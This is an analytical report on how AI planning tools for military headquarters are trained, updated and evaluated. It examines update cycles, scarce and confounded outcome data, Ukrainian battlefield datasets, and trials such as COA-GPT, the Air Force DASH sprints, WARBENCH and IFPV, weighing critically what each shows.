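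RAND defines the rate of environment change as how long conditions take to change enough to make past tactics and learning outdated. Chess scores 0 because its board, pieces and rules never change. Sensor management, in which an officer aboard a radar aircraft directs its sensors to find and identify other aircraft, scores 3 because the weather, the enemy's forces and the rules of engagement may change often. All ten games score 0, while the C2 processes range from 1 for planning Tomahawk missile strikes to 4 for nuclear retargeting. The zeros overstate the contrast a little, since chess players invent new openings to surprise one another. RAND also had only one serving or retired officer rate each C2 process, so it could not test whether a second officer would agree.

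RAND then asked AI experts which capabilities a system needs for each kind of difficulty. Forty-nine experts, most of them from research centres and government laboratories, took part in an online panel in late 2019. In the first round they rated 80 combinations of ten problem characteristics and eight capabilities on a scale from 1 to 9 and explained their ratings. In the second they saw and discussed one another's answers, and in the third, which only 25 completed, they could revise their own. RAND measured disagreement by the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and allowed a wider gap when the median was far from the middle of the scale. The experts disagreed on eight combinations after the first round and three after the last.

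The experts rated 36 combinations as extremely important. RAND found that robustness was essential for nine of the ten characteristics, assuredness for seven and learning for six. Assuredness means that an expert can determine whether the system works as intended. The six characteristics for which learning was essential included a fast-changing environment but not high operational stakes. In the first round, six experts warned of trial-and-error mistakes in high-stakes settings but still gave learning a middling importance. Two others thought learning was unimportant there because the risks of a preprogrammed system may be better understood.

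Comments on learning were mixed even for changing environments. Nineteen said that learning lets a system adapt, but three called learning a possible liability because a model may give too much weight to stale data. Four suggested that transferring old knowledge to new problems might matter more than learning online. Eighteen said that a system adapts faster when it needs less data, so the time spent collecting data is part of the problem.

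### When an update arrives too late

The update cycle is the time from a change in conditions to the use of a tested model that reflects it. For a retrained model to be of any use under the new conditions,

detection + data collection + training + testing + release < T

where T is how long the new conditions last. If U is the total on the left, the new model is current for T − U days, or not at all if U is T or more. The table gives two illustrative cycles for conditions that hold for 14 days.

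| Stage | Slow cycle (days) | Fast cycle (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 1 |
| Data collection | 5 | 2 |
| Training | 1 | 0.5 |
| Testing | 4 | 1 |
| Release | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total update cycle | 14 | 5 |
| Time the new model is current | 0 | 9 |

The slow cycle delivers its model on the day conditions change again, so the model is never current. The fast cycle gives the staff a current model for 9 of every 14 days. Even if more computing power made training instantaneous, the slow cycle would be only one day shorter. Starting a new training run every morning would not help much either, because nobody can collect data on a change before it happens.

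Nobody knows T in advance. RAND gives the example of an estimate that knowledge will stay valid for at least two weeks but probably not more than a month. Over that range, the slow cycle yields between 0 and about 16 useful days, and the fast one yields between 9 and about 25.

Planning time reduces these figures further. If a staff begins an air tasking order three days before the missions it covers, a model released on day 5 first affects missions on day 8. If conditions change on day 14, the model benefits six days of flying instead of nine.

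The inequality applies to knowledge held in a model's parameters. If missile range is an input to the planner, an officer who learns the new figure can type it in, with no need to collect data or retrain. An outdated model also doesn't become useless all at once, since a change in missile range doesn't make its fuel estimates less accurate. A model that performs acceptably under both old and new conditions needs no update, which is a good reason for the experts to have put robustness first. Retraining can even make a model perform worse if it fits the model closely to conditions that no longer hold when the update arrives.

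### The pace of adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gives some real values for T, though in months instead of days. Russia's jet-powered drones threatened the cheap layer of air defence that spares Ukraine from using expensive missiles on every target, according to Vivdych's report of 1 September 2026. At the beginning of that summer, Ukraine was intercepting 50–60% of them. Mukhina (2026) reported on 6 October in *Ukraine's war leadership sets new electronic warfare tasks* that they were still getting past nearly half of the defences. By 3 December the interception rate had reached 77.4%, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures cited by Muchitsch (2026) in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*.

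The recovery thus took up to six months. The figures are only a rough measure of adaptation, because they come from the defending side and because interception rates also depend on the weather and on how many drones arrive at once. Muchitsch describes a repeating pattern in which Russia gains an advantage with a new weapon and Ukraine wears that advantage down within months.

Electronic warfare has driven a similar exchange. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that steers itself depends less on that link. In June 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* listed greater autonomy to avoid Russian jamming among the innovations that had helped Ukraine reverse recent Russian gains. Ukraine also changed how its military was organised. *Winning Time* (Honcharuk, 2026) recounts that in late 2023 military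 leaders had to decide whether to create a separate branch for unmanned systems. They did so.

If conditions last for an illustrative 120 days, even the 14-day cycle leaves a model current for 106 of them. But whole classes of weapon change over months, which includes the time needed to design and build hardware and train crews. A new flight path or radio frequency requires no manufacturing and can appear much sooner. A model that predicts where drones will fly may therefore go out of date far more quickly than one that predicts how well interceptors will perform against them.

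This evidence matters to headquarters planning mainly because planners use facts such as interception rates. A staff defending the port from a raid of 100 jet-powered drones would expect about 45 to get through at a 55% interception rate and about 23 at the December rate, and would position its remaining defences accordingly. An officer can update that rate by hand because it is a single number. Much of the rest of the planning problem changes more slowly, including the distances between bases, the fuel tankers carry and the time crews need to rearm an aircraft.

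Headquarters also get feedback more slowly than drone crews. A crew learns within minutes whether an interception worked and may try many times in a night. A headquarters sees the results of one day's plan at a time, and many causes affect them. It may therefore take longer than a drone unit to detect a change, even where its conditions change less often. RAND's ratings suggest that the pace of change also varies across headquarters work, since operational assessment scored 1 for environment change and the Army's intelligence preparation of the battlefield scored 3. The latest interception rate matters little for a contingency plan, which takes years to write. Planners would do better to test the plan against a range of rates, because several new generations of drones may appear before anyone uses it.

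## The data a mission planner learns from

Retraining a planning system after conditions change requires data about the new conditions, and planning data are harder to collect than most. To turn a plan into a training example, somebody has to record what the staff knew, what they decided and how well the decision turned out, whereas an aerial photograph only needs an analyst to mark the object of interest, such as a launcher.

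### What a training example contains

With s for the estimate of the situation and p for the plan, as before, a complete example is

e = (s, P, p, y, v)

P is the set of plans the staff considered, y is what happened after it carried out the chosen plan p, and v is a judgement of how good that result was for the objective g. In the port example, s holds the suspected launcher sites, the available aircraft and the weather. P contains the two courses of action, and p is the one the commander chose, sending aircraft to hunt the launchers. Suppose the result y is that the aircraft destroy two launchers, but one aircraft is lost and a missile closes the port for nine hours. The judgement v depends on g. A commander who needed to unload a convoy that day would rate the result badly, while one who wanted to wear down the missile force might be satisfied.

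The record of the situation, s, has to show what the staff believed at the time, including its mistakes. If analysts later correct a launcher's position and the database overwrites the old entry, a model trained on the corrected data learns to plan with information that a staff would not have when planning. A store of facts that changes by the minute, like Maven's, is useful for this training only if somebody keeps dated copies.

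*Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020) lists 22 data inputs for software that helps plan attacks on enemy air defences. They include weather, target locations, rules of engagement and reports from earlier missions. The list includes the force's own plan but has no entry for plans the staff rejected. A model that learns to choose between plans needs those rejected plans, even though software can run a mission without them. Lingel and colleagues also urge the Air Force to adopt a policy for saving and tagging the data its operations centres produce.

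Some models don't need every part of the example. A model that imitates staffs needs only s and p, and it will copy their habits whether or not those habits worked. One that forecasts results also needs y. To recommend a plan, software has to compare the value of several, so it needs v and some evidence about plans the commander did not choose.

### Where examples come from

RAND judged the data for a C2 problem by their quantity, quality and representativeness, and pointed out that these can vary independently. For example, a simulator might produce unlimited clean examples that cover only a small part of what could happen, and a few poor records might still be a fair sample of real operations. The main sources differ roughly as follows.

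| Source | Quantity | Quality | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational records | Large for small, frequent actions; small for whole campaigns | Real outcomes, often late and partly wrong | Good for the war that produced them, uncertain for the next |
| Exercises | Small | Organisers know where both sides were | Real crews and equipment, but a pretend enemy |
| Wargames | Small | Players can explain their choices; rules or umpires decide the results | Can include wars that have not happened |
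| Simulators | Almost unlimited | Complete and exact | Limited to what the programmers included |
| Expert ratings | Limited by experts' time | Experts may disagree | Can cover rare events that experts can imagine |
| Synthetic scenarios | Large once software writes them | Plausible, but without outcomes | Depends on the software and on who checks it |

Recording more data does not necessarily fill the gaps. Radar aircraft record vast amounts on every mission, and crews can measure how well their sensors work on a test range. Simulating an enemy's electronic countermeasures is harder, according to RAND, so the data are thinnest on how the enemy will respond. Exercises supply some of the missing data. Lingel and colleagues suggested using Red Flag, a large U.S. air combat exercise, as a source of training data alongside simulation. Its aggressor pilots can imitate an enemy's known tactics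 but can't show what new ones that enemy will develop.

Some kinds of planning rely almost entirely on expert opinion. The recovery of isolated personnel, such as shot-down aircrew, has almost no historical data for training, so for its case study of that problem RAND built a model of a two-round contest from an interview with a specialist. The specialist rated how strongly each condition or action would help or hinder another as low (0.3), medium (0.6) or high (0.9), with a minus sign for hindrance. For example, air superiority got −0.9 for its effect on the enemy's chance of putting fighter patrols near the crash site. The model needed 134 of these ratings. A computer could then use them to compare many sequences of moves, but the results are only as good as one person's judgement, and there is no set of past rescues to check them against.

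### Why records of real plans can mislead

Major wars are rare, and the records of one war cover one set of opponents, places and weapons. A million records of drone attacks in eastern Ukraine contain very little about refuelling aircraft over the Pacific. Smaller operations are more frequent, but a model trained on them may plan as if the opponent can't threaten airfields or tankers.

Even in a long war, a staff sees only the outcome of the plan it carried out. If aircraft hunt the launchers and the port closes anyway, nobody can know whether patrols would have kept it open. Comparing days with hunts to days with patrols doesn't solve the problem, because commanders have reasons for choosing one or the other. In the illustrative records below, they usually order a hunt when they know where the launchers are and a patrol when they don't.

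| Knowledge of launcher sites | Hunts that succeed | Patrols that succeed | Number of hunts and patrols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 85% | 90 and 10 |
| Poor | 30% | 50% | 10 and 90 |
| All records together | 75% | 53.5% | 100 and 100 |

Patrols do better in both rows, but hunts look much better overall because commanders ordered most of them in easy conditions. A model that sees only the totals will recommend the wrong plan. Statisticians call this confounding. Recording how well the staff knew the sites would correct it here, which is another reason to preserve s. If the commander acted on a hunch that nobody wrote down, the correction is impossible. Where a staff considers two options equally good, it could pick between them at random and get a fair comparison. That might be acceptable for supply routes, but it would be hard to justify when lives depend on the choice. (Records also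 become distorted when a model's own recommendations decide which plans a force tries.)

Damage reports add errors of their own. Smoke may hide a target, a decoy may burn like a real launcher, and a photograph that settles the question may arrive days later. Suppose one plan really succeeds 70% of the time and another 50%, while reports are right in 80% of cases. The reported rates will be 62% and 50%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, so a staff needs almost three times as many missions to detect it with the same confidence. More data can make up for random errors like these, but not for crews consistently reporting more hits than they achieve.

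Secrecy can keep even good records apart. Lingel and colleagues found that air operations centres hold data at several classification levels on air-gapped systems, which have no physical connection to one another. The intelligence behind a plan may be on one network and the mission's result on another, and fewer people would be allowed to open a file that combined them. Companies also work with their own collections. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the firm Enabled Intelligence would train models on 500,000 hours of video. A headquarters would need the rights to such a collection to train its own planner on it.

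### Ten factors and 200 exercises

Complete and accessible records would still cover few of the situations a staff might face. Suppose, for illustration, that ten factors affect an air plan, among them weather, jamming, the number of tankers and how often launchers move, and that each can take three values. They combine into

3¹⁰ = 59,049 situations

A force that held 200 exercises a year, each in a different situation, would cover 0.3% of the situations in the first year and need almost three centuries to cover the rest.

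A model that generalises doesn't need data on every combination of factors, because it estimates the effect of each factor and combines the estimates. If each factor raises or lowers the result by the same amount whatever the others are, the model needs one starting value and two adjustments for each of the ten factors, or 21 numbers in total. Two hundred exercises are plenty for that. But factors may interact. Losing a tanker, for example, may matter more in bad weather. Allowing every pair of factors to interact adds four numbers for each of the 45 pairs, which brings the total to 201, one more than the number of exercises. The model can still learn, provided that the factors in most pairs interact little and that it can find the few pairs that matter.

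It also matters which 200 situations the force picks. If they were spread evenly, each combination of values for any two factors would appear about 22 times. If satellite navigation works normally in 195 of them, only five show what happens without it. Running more exercises on the ten listed factors would not reveal an eleventh that nobody thought of. Training on data from another field can help, but not reliably. Lingel and colleagues warn that an image model first trained on images of people, animals and cars may perform poorly on military vehicles in satellite pictures, even after further training on seemingly sufficient data.

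### Learning in a simulator

A simulator is the obvious remedy for scarce data because it can run all 59,049 situations overnight, provided its programmers have included the ten factors. Lingel and colleagues wrote in 2020 that real-world data were lacking and that simulated data might not apply. They thought simulated data suited flying hundreds of small surveillance drones better than attacking air defences, because the two sides would react to each other less.

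A model trained in a simulator learns the simulator's assumptions. Wargame software for large formations often reduces a unit to a symbol on a hexagonal grid with a single number for its combat power, as Park, Shim and Kim (2026) describe in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*. If that number stays at 100 when the unit runs low on fuel, a model can win simulated battles by ignoring fuel, and more training will only make it better at winning that way. Developers can vary the quantities they are unsure of, for example by picking a new missile range between 40 and 80 kilometres for each run, so that the model has to find plans that work across those values. But varying the missile's range won't prepare the model for moving launchers if every simulated launcher stays still.

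RAND showed in 2021 how much one imperfection, a noisy sensor, can matter. Its researchers modified the computer game StarCraft II so that an agent flew a sensor around a map with no obstacles and labelled two ground units, one friendly and one hostile, as they drove in overlapping circles. The agent could score up to ten points for each unit, one for every consecutive game frame in which it held the correct label. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in one version with a perfect sensor and in another with a sensor that became less accurate with distance. From five pixels away, on a screen 32 pixels wide, the noisy sensor was right only half the time, no better than chance.

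With the perfect sensor, the agent scored close to the maximum of 20 after about 50 hours of game time. With the noisy one, it still scored below 10 after 200 hours and had not learned to watch both units. The researchers then supplied a model of the sensor, made up of tables showing how often it gave each reading at each distance. A separate program used the tables to calculate which position would yield the most information, and the agent learned when to follow its recommendations. This version scored above 10 despite the noise, although it learned more slowly than the agent with a perfect sensor.

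A modest amount of engineering knowledge thus achieved what 200 hours of experience had not. That is encouraging for planners, since a force can measure many of its own sensors, aircraft and weapons on a test range. However, the experiment favored this approach because the researchers had created the noise themselves and could describe it correctly. An opponent that jams the sensor changes the error rates, so the tables may no longer be accurate and would need to be checked. RAND expected that users could switch to a different sensor by replacing the tables, but didn't test this.

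The learning algorithm dates from 2016, and the hours it needed are a poor guide to what the agents of late 2026 would need. The best of these agents have mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but those games have no equivalent of a sensor that is wrong half the time.

### Doctrine in the prompt

Language models changed what data a developer has to collect. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the U.S. Army Research Laboratory used GPT-4 Turbo without giving it past plans to train on. In the prompt, the text the model works from, they described the mission, the terrain and the position of every unit, and added a few sentences of doctrine naming the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks. Within seconds, the model returned a course of action with one order for each unit. A person could then correct the plan in ordinary language, and the model would write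 a new version.

COA-GPT was tested on a river crossing in a modified StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 hostile ones. The best earlier program, a reinforcement learner, had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT trained on none, and its plans scored higher on average even before any human feedback. After two fixed rounds of feedback, its best version came within 3.4% of the average score of an expert who had played the game with mouse and keyboard. GPT-4 Turbo, the language model COA-GPT uses, had itself needed enormous amounts of training data, but this was general text that OpenAI had already collected.

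The results look less impressive given how the enemy behaved and how the battles were scored. The game's software controlled the enemy, which moved to fixed positions at the crossings and fired on whatever came within range. All 112,000 battles were therefore fought against the same simple opponent. The score gave 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted 10 for each friendly unit lost, so a one-for-one exchange left it unchanged. COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because it gave each unit one order at the start, while the other methods kept adjusting theirs. They also say the system adapts to new terrain and forces without retraining, but they tested it on only one scenario.

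Language models have improved greatly since then, and newer projects use them to produce data as well as plans. Realistic training scenarios take so much time and expertise to write that forces have few, and those few are not very diverse. In *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios*, Hans, Ustun and colleagues (2025) divided the work among several GPT-4o agents, with an existing Army scenario set in the Pacific as a reference. They sorted the parts of a scenario by how far they trusted the software. It could turn finished decisions into the formal language of an order by itself. It could also estimate where units would be at a given hour, but an expert had to check the estimate. People kept the parts that called for subjective or creative judgement, and the software only suggested options.

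The agents misread distances and directions when they had only a written description of the map, and irrelevant features in large, detailed map images confused them. Hans and colleagues got better results from simplified drawings that showed only the relevant places and obstacles. A scenario of this kind supplies s and can suggest several, potentially many, plans for P. It has no y until somebody plays it out in an exercise, a wargame or a simulator, and that y will reflect the defects of the method used.

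Developers have also tuned models on military material, though the published examples mostly teach facts. Zhang and Li (2025), in *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs*, mention MilChat, a Chinese system from 2024 that adapts an open model to answer questions about enemy equipment offline. Park and colleagues come closer to training on plans, proposing wargaming models that learn from historical combat data, doctrine and the courses of action that officers picked as best in tactical discussions. Those choices would give a model many examples of what officers prefer, which may not be what works. Park and colleagues report no trial of their design, and they note that secrecy leaves few public evaluations of any complete system.

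### Battlefield collections

Ukraine now has more data from a current war than any simulator project could collect. Its armed forces share a digital map called DELTA, which gathered 820,000 reports on the results of engagements in a year, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). Monthly confirmed drone strikes and shoot-downs rose from 105,798 in January to 200,218 in June. If the rise was steady, those six months would total over 900,000, more than the figure for the whole year, so the two counts must cover different things, and anyone training a mission planner on them would need to know what each covers.

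These confirmed strikes come from a bonus scheme that awards units points for proven hits. The scheme gives crews a good reason to document hits, but a model also needs records of failed attempts. A route with 200 hits in 400 attempts is much better than one with 200 in 2,000, but both would look the same in a list of hits. Points may also influence which targets crews choose, in which case the data partly reflect how many points each target is worth.

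DELTA's Mission Control module comes closest to a set of planning examples. Crews enter the type of drone, the route and the mission, and the module had produced more than 150,000 reports by early March 2026, according to the ministry's *Over 150,000 digital reports*. The minister had ordered its launch only at the end of January, so crews were filing roughly 4,000 a day. The ministry's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem* adds that the module records every drone operation, from reconnaissance and strikes to supply and evacuation, and gives commanders plans and assessments of performance. These records cover p, y and at least some of s. The ministry's descriptions do not mention any way to record the plans a crew rejected or why it rejected them. The missions are also small compared with an air headquarters' tasking order, which involves far more decisions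 than a single drone's route. A headquarters that issues one order a day completes only 365 in a year.

Ukraine's most widely shared collection is for recognising objects. Avengers Labs, a training platform run by the ministry, holds 5 million labelled video frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* reports that a detector trained on these frames finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but gives no rate of false alarms. The frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*. That suggests roughly a hundred or more frames per flight. Many of these will look alike, so the number of different situations is closer to the number of flights than to the number of frames.

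Britain signed an agreement to use the platform in August, and Germany signed a similar one in April, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*. Up to 12 companies may train models there under the British agreement, but the data may not leave the platform, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. That restriction protects Ukraine's secrets but makes the frames harder to combine with a partner's own classified records. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering using the data for "decision support" as well as target identification, as Rozouvan (2026) reported in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Labelled frames can improve the inputs a planner receives, but they contain no decisions to learn from.

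A second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, lets Ukrainian companies train and test algorithms in a secure environment that involves the American software firm Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). More than 100 companies were using it by June. The ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* lists uses that mostly concern guidance, navigation and detection, but one is forecasting enemy actions within DELTA. Forecasts are easier to score than plans, because the staff learn the enemy's next move whichever plan they pick. The exception is when the plan itself changes that move.

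### Outcomes for evaluation

A developer can now get doctrine from manuals, alternative plans from a language model, and situations from software or the battlefield. Trustworthy data on how plans turned out remains scarce. A developer needs this data even for a planner that learned nothing from past plans, because there is no other way to find out whether its plans are good. Famous battles make poor test cases because a language model's training data probably includes how they ended. Keeping test cases out of the training data is difficult enough to need its own rules.

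Without real outcomes, researchers often measure something easier. Zhang and Li ran five simulated cases ten times each and had language models write reports on the results, with recommendations for both sides. Three people and three language models graded the reports on accuracy and practicality (30% each) and completeness and layout (20% each). On one type of report, the language models' average grade for the best system was one point out of ten higher than the people's. Nobody tested the recommendations in another simulation, so the grades don't measure whether following them would have helped either side.

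A headquarters could learn more from the plans it already carries out by recording the situation, the options and a simulator's forecast for every option before each mission. Afterwards, people who had not written the plan would determine the result. If plans given a 70% chance of success succeed about that often, the simulator's forecasts for the rejected plans deserve some trust too. They deserve less trust when a rejected plan differs greatly from anything the force has tried, which is also when a new idea would be most valuable.

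## How fixed models handle unfamiliar planning problems

Since trustworthy records of how plans turned out are so scarce, a force might prefer not to train on them during a war at all. It could keep a fixed model and give it current facts instead. In the earlier notation, the new plan would be p′ = f(s′, m, θ, g). The staff updates the situation s, while the parameters θ keep the values they had when testers approved them. The argument for working this way has four premises:

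1. The staff can find out what has changed and tell the model in time.
2. The model makes good use of facts that its training did not cover.
3. Given the same facts again, it produces much the same plan, so tests show how it will behave in use.
4. A plan that is sound on the known facts still works when the opponent reacts to it.

If all four claims are true, learning during operations adds risk for little benefit. Trials from 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence that models can use unfamiliar facts, but much less evidence for the other three claims.

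### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force compared software with staff in three experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). They concerned battle management, which means directing forces during a fight, so the problems were smaller than a daily air tasking order. After DASH-1, in April, the Air Force claimed that software had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

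The task in DASH-2, held that summer, was to pick the best available weapon system for each target. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this by hand and had two weeks to build software to help. Crews with the software then competed against crews without it on speed, number of options and quality. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Henley describes the software as being as accurate as people, and adds that a single adjustment to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

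Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, gave the press a more cautious account. Staff had taken about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times faster per plan. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

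The two accounts are compatible, because crews make mistakes too. However, "on par" means little without the crews' error rate, which Henley does not give. Checking also uses up much of the time saved. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of a tool's plans are sound and an officer needs two minutes to check each one. Finding three sound plans takes 3 / 0.7 ≈ 4.3 checks on average, or just under nine minutes. The crew needed 16 minutes to write three plans, which may also have contained errors. The software is still faster, but only about twice as fast. This assumes that the officer catches every error, which becomes less likely if staff rely on the tool too heavily.

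The cloud error shows that giving a fixed model tonight's weather does not help if nothing in the model compares the weather with what a sensor needs. General Claude expected developers to add such factors once they had more than two weeks, but they would do this by reprogramming the software, which would not learn anything itself.

In September, DASH-3 used harder and less familiar problems. American, Canadian and British operators took part, again with six companies and an Air Force team. The operators had to plan an airstrike, reroute aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. According to Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. The software needed less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options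 were viable. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley) gives both sets of figures.

Ohlund explained some of the gap in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but not the other kinds of warfare involved, and one had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. Unlike the best tools, people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure. An experienced joint staff would therefore probably do better than 48% on problems it knows.

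Comparing people with the best of several tools also overstates the software's advantage a little. If seven equally good tools each wrote 30 plans, and each plan had an 85% chance of being sound, the best score would average about 93%. Luck on that scale cannot explain a 49-point gap, but Henley does not report the other tools' scores, which would show how typical 97% was. Henley also does not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

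Even so, DASH-3 is good evidence that software can plan with facts it was never trained on. The scenario was new to the tools as well, and neither account describes any tool changing its own parameters during the trial. COA-GPT had earlier done something similar on its river crossing. But the company behind the best tool in DASH-3 had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the tool could use. In a war, somebody would have to repeat at least part of that work whenever the briefing changed, and neither account gives the time it took.

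The DASH results do not cover an opponent who studies the plans and adapts to them, months of repeated use, or real outcomes. Judgements that a plan was "viable" were made before anyone had carried it out. Organisers also improvised the weather, announcing airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. Henley (2026) reported in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that a two-week successor in 2026, called MASH, brought several AI tools together within that larger process.

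### Thunderforge's 36%

Thunderforge works at a higher level than the DASH tools, and its tasks include drafting whole operations plans and orders, according to DefenseScoop. The performance figure cited for it, a 36% cut in strategic and operational planning time, comes from *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page on Defense One's website that Scale AI, Thunderforge's supplier, sponsored to promote its eBook. Scale AI gives no baseline, sample or method there.

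No independent test behind the figure appears to be public. In June 2025 U.S. Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy (Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025)). The exercise was an opportunity to run such a test by comparing teams with and without the software. In a paper urging NATO to adopt its agents, Scale AI has told European readers that the agents are already proven in American pilot systems.

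Some descriptions apply the 36% figure to mission analysis, the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require, but Scale AI's page applies it to planning time as a whole. Instructors and students at the U.S. Army's staff college are a better source on mission analysis alone. Their experiment with AI agents, described in Small Wars Journal and unconnected with Thunderforge, found gains in efficiency and good written products, but also a need for human oversight.

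Taken at face value, a 36% time saving would mean that a contingency plan that now takes 24 to 36 months to produce would take 15 to 23 months. A headquarters could then bring in new facts sooner, but the saving would not show that the plan dealt with those facts any better.

### When the facts are missing or contradictory

DASH-3 gave people and software a tidy briefing, but intelligence in war has gaps and contradictions. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how these flaws affect language models' plans. The researchers wrote 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, replaced the names of countries, places and weapons with generic ones, and discarded scenarios that models appeared to have memorised. In January and February 2026 they gave the scenarios to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each plan earned up to three points for choosing the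 right targets, three for allocating forces, two for timing and two for protecting its own troops. The paper converts the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

With complete information, the large models did well on conventional problems and worse on irregular ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94 in open terrain and 0.80 in cities, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.85 and 0.64. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.83 in even contests but 0.51 where one side outnumbered the other by more than three to one. Li and colleagues suspect that training data contain far more about wars between states than about insurgencies. Urban and irregular problems may also be harder, and we can't distinguish the two explanations without scores from human officers.

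The researchers then removed or falsified details. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with all details present. Removing 20% of them barely lowered its score, removing 40% lowered it to 0.74, and removing 60% lowered it to 0.52. Contradictory details lowered the score more than missing ones. When 40% of the details were replaced with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, it fell to 0.48.

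How the models failed is perhaps more useful to know than their scores. When the text about terrain and civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, they often just compared the numbers. When two reports conflicted, they tended to follow one arbitrarily and ignore the conflict. They did not usually become more cautious or ask for the missing information, so an officer reading the plan might see no sign that half of its basis was in doubt. A retrained model would not necessarily do better, because retraining does not make a false report true, so sources need to be checked before anyone enters them.

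The benchmark also tested whether plans complied with the law of war. In cases where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92% of the time, and the small models, which can run offline on a laptop, complied 31% to 39% of the time. Most violations happened because a model overlooked the constraint. When models reasoned step by step before answering, compliance rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, so part of the problem can be fixed without retraining. A headquarters that lost its communications and fell back on a laptop would have a much weaker planner, even if its facts were up to date.

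Three of the nine language models tested also did the scoring, using checklists that experts in military law had designed. In a check on 27 scenarios, models using the checklists agreed with human experts about legal violations 89% of the time. That check does not show that the tactical scores are right. Newer models have since replaced those tested and may handle gaps better.

### Plans that meet a reacting opponent

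A plan can use every fact correctly and still fail because the enemy moves. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes plans and then tests them in simulated combat. Bombers, supported by fighters, must get past layered air defences and destroy a command centre. One language-model agent proposes routes, another estimates success, losses and time, and a third coordinates the aircraft. A rule-based program then checks for impossible actions and returns them for repair.

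When the work was divided, the plans succeeded in 86% of simulated runs, compared with 72% when a single model wrote the whole plan in one step. Huang and colleagues report this as a 19.4% improvement, which is the relative increase; the difference is 14 percentage points. Average aircraft losses fell from 2.28 to 1.33. The planner achieved these gains without learning from the battles. However, the opponent in these runs could not predict the bombers' movements.

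For a harder test, the researchers trained a language model on battles from the simulator so that the defenders could predict where aircraft were going and aim there. The attackers had to follow their plan without changing it. The table shows how often plans written by two general-purpose models succeeded.

| Plans written by | Difficulty | Simple opponent | Opponent that predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
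| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Easy | 58.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Difficult | 54.7% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Easy | 53.3% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Difficult | 65.3% | 53.3% |

Success fell by 9 points on average. The multi-agent planner did better than either model, succeeding 61% of the time across both difficulties. One of seven plans it produced succeeded 84% of the time against the simple opponent but 53% against the predicting one. That plan would have looked like the best of the seven in a test without a capable opponent.

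The quality of the simulated opponent therefore matters a great deal. One version of the predicting model had learned to treat all aircraft as equally important, and four of the seven plans did better against it than against the simple opponent. Two of them improved by only 2 percentage points, but the largest rise was from 62% to 90%. Huang and colleagues think decoys misled the defenders. A headquarters that tested its plans against such an opponent would be more confident in them, with less justification, than if it had used the simple one.

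Huang and colleagues also compared the simulator's ranking of seven plans with rankings by human experts and a language model, who judged the plans by reading them. The experts' ranking differed from the simulator's only in swapping the top two plans. The language model agreed with the simulator on three places, and ranked fourth a plan that suffered severe losses and came sixth in simulation. These results are reasonable evidence for using simulation rather than a language model to judge plans, but weak evidence for using it rather than experienced officers, at least on a task this small, with a flat map and battles of at most 20 simulated seconds.

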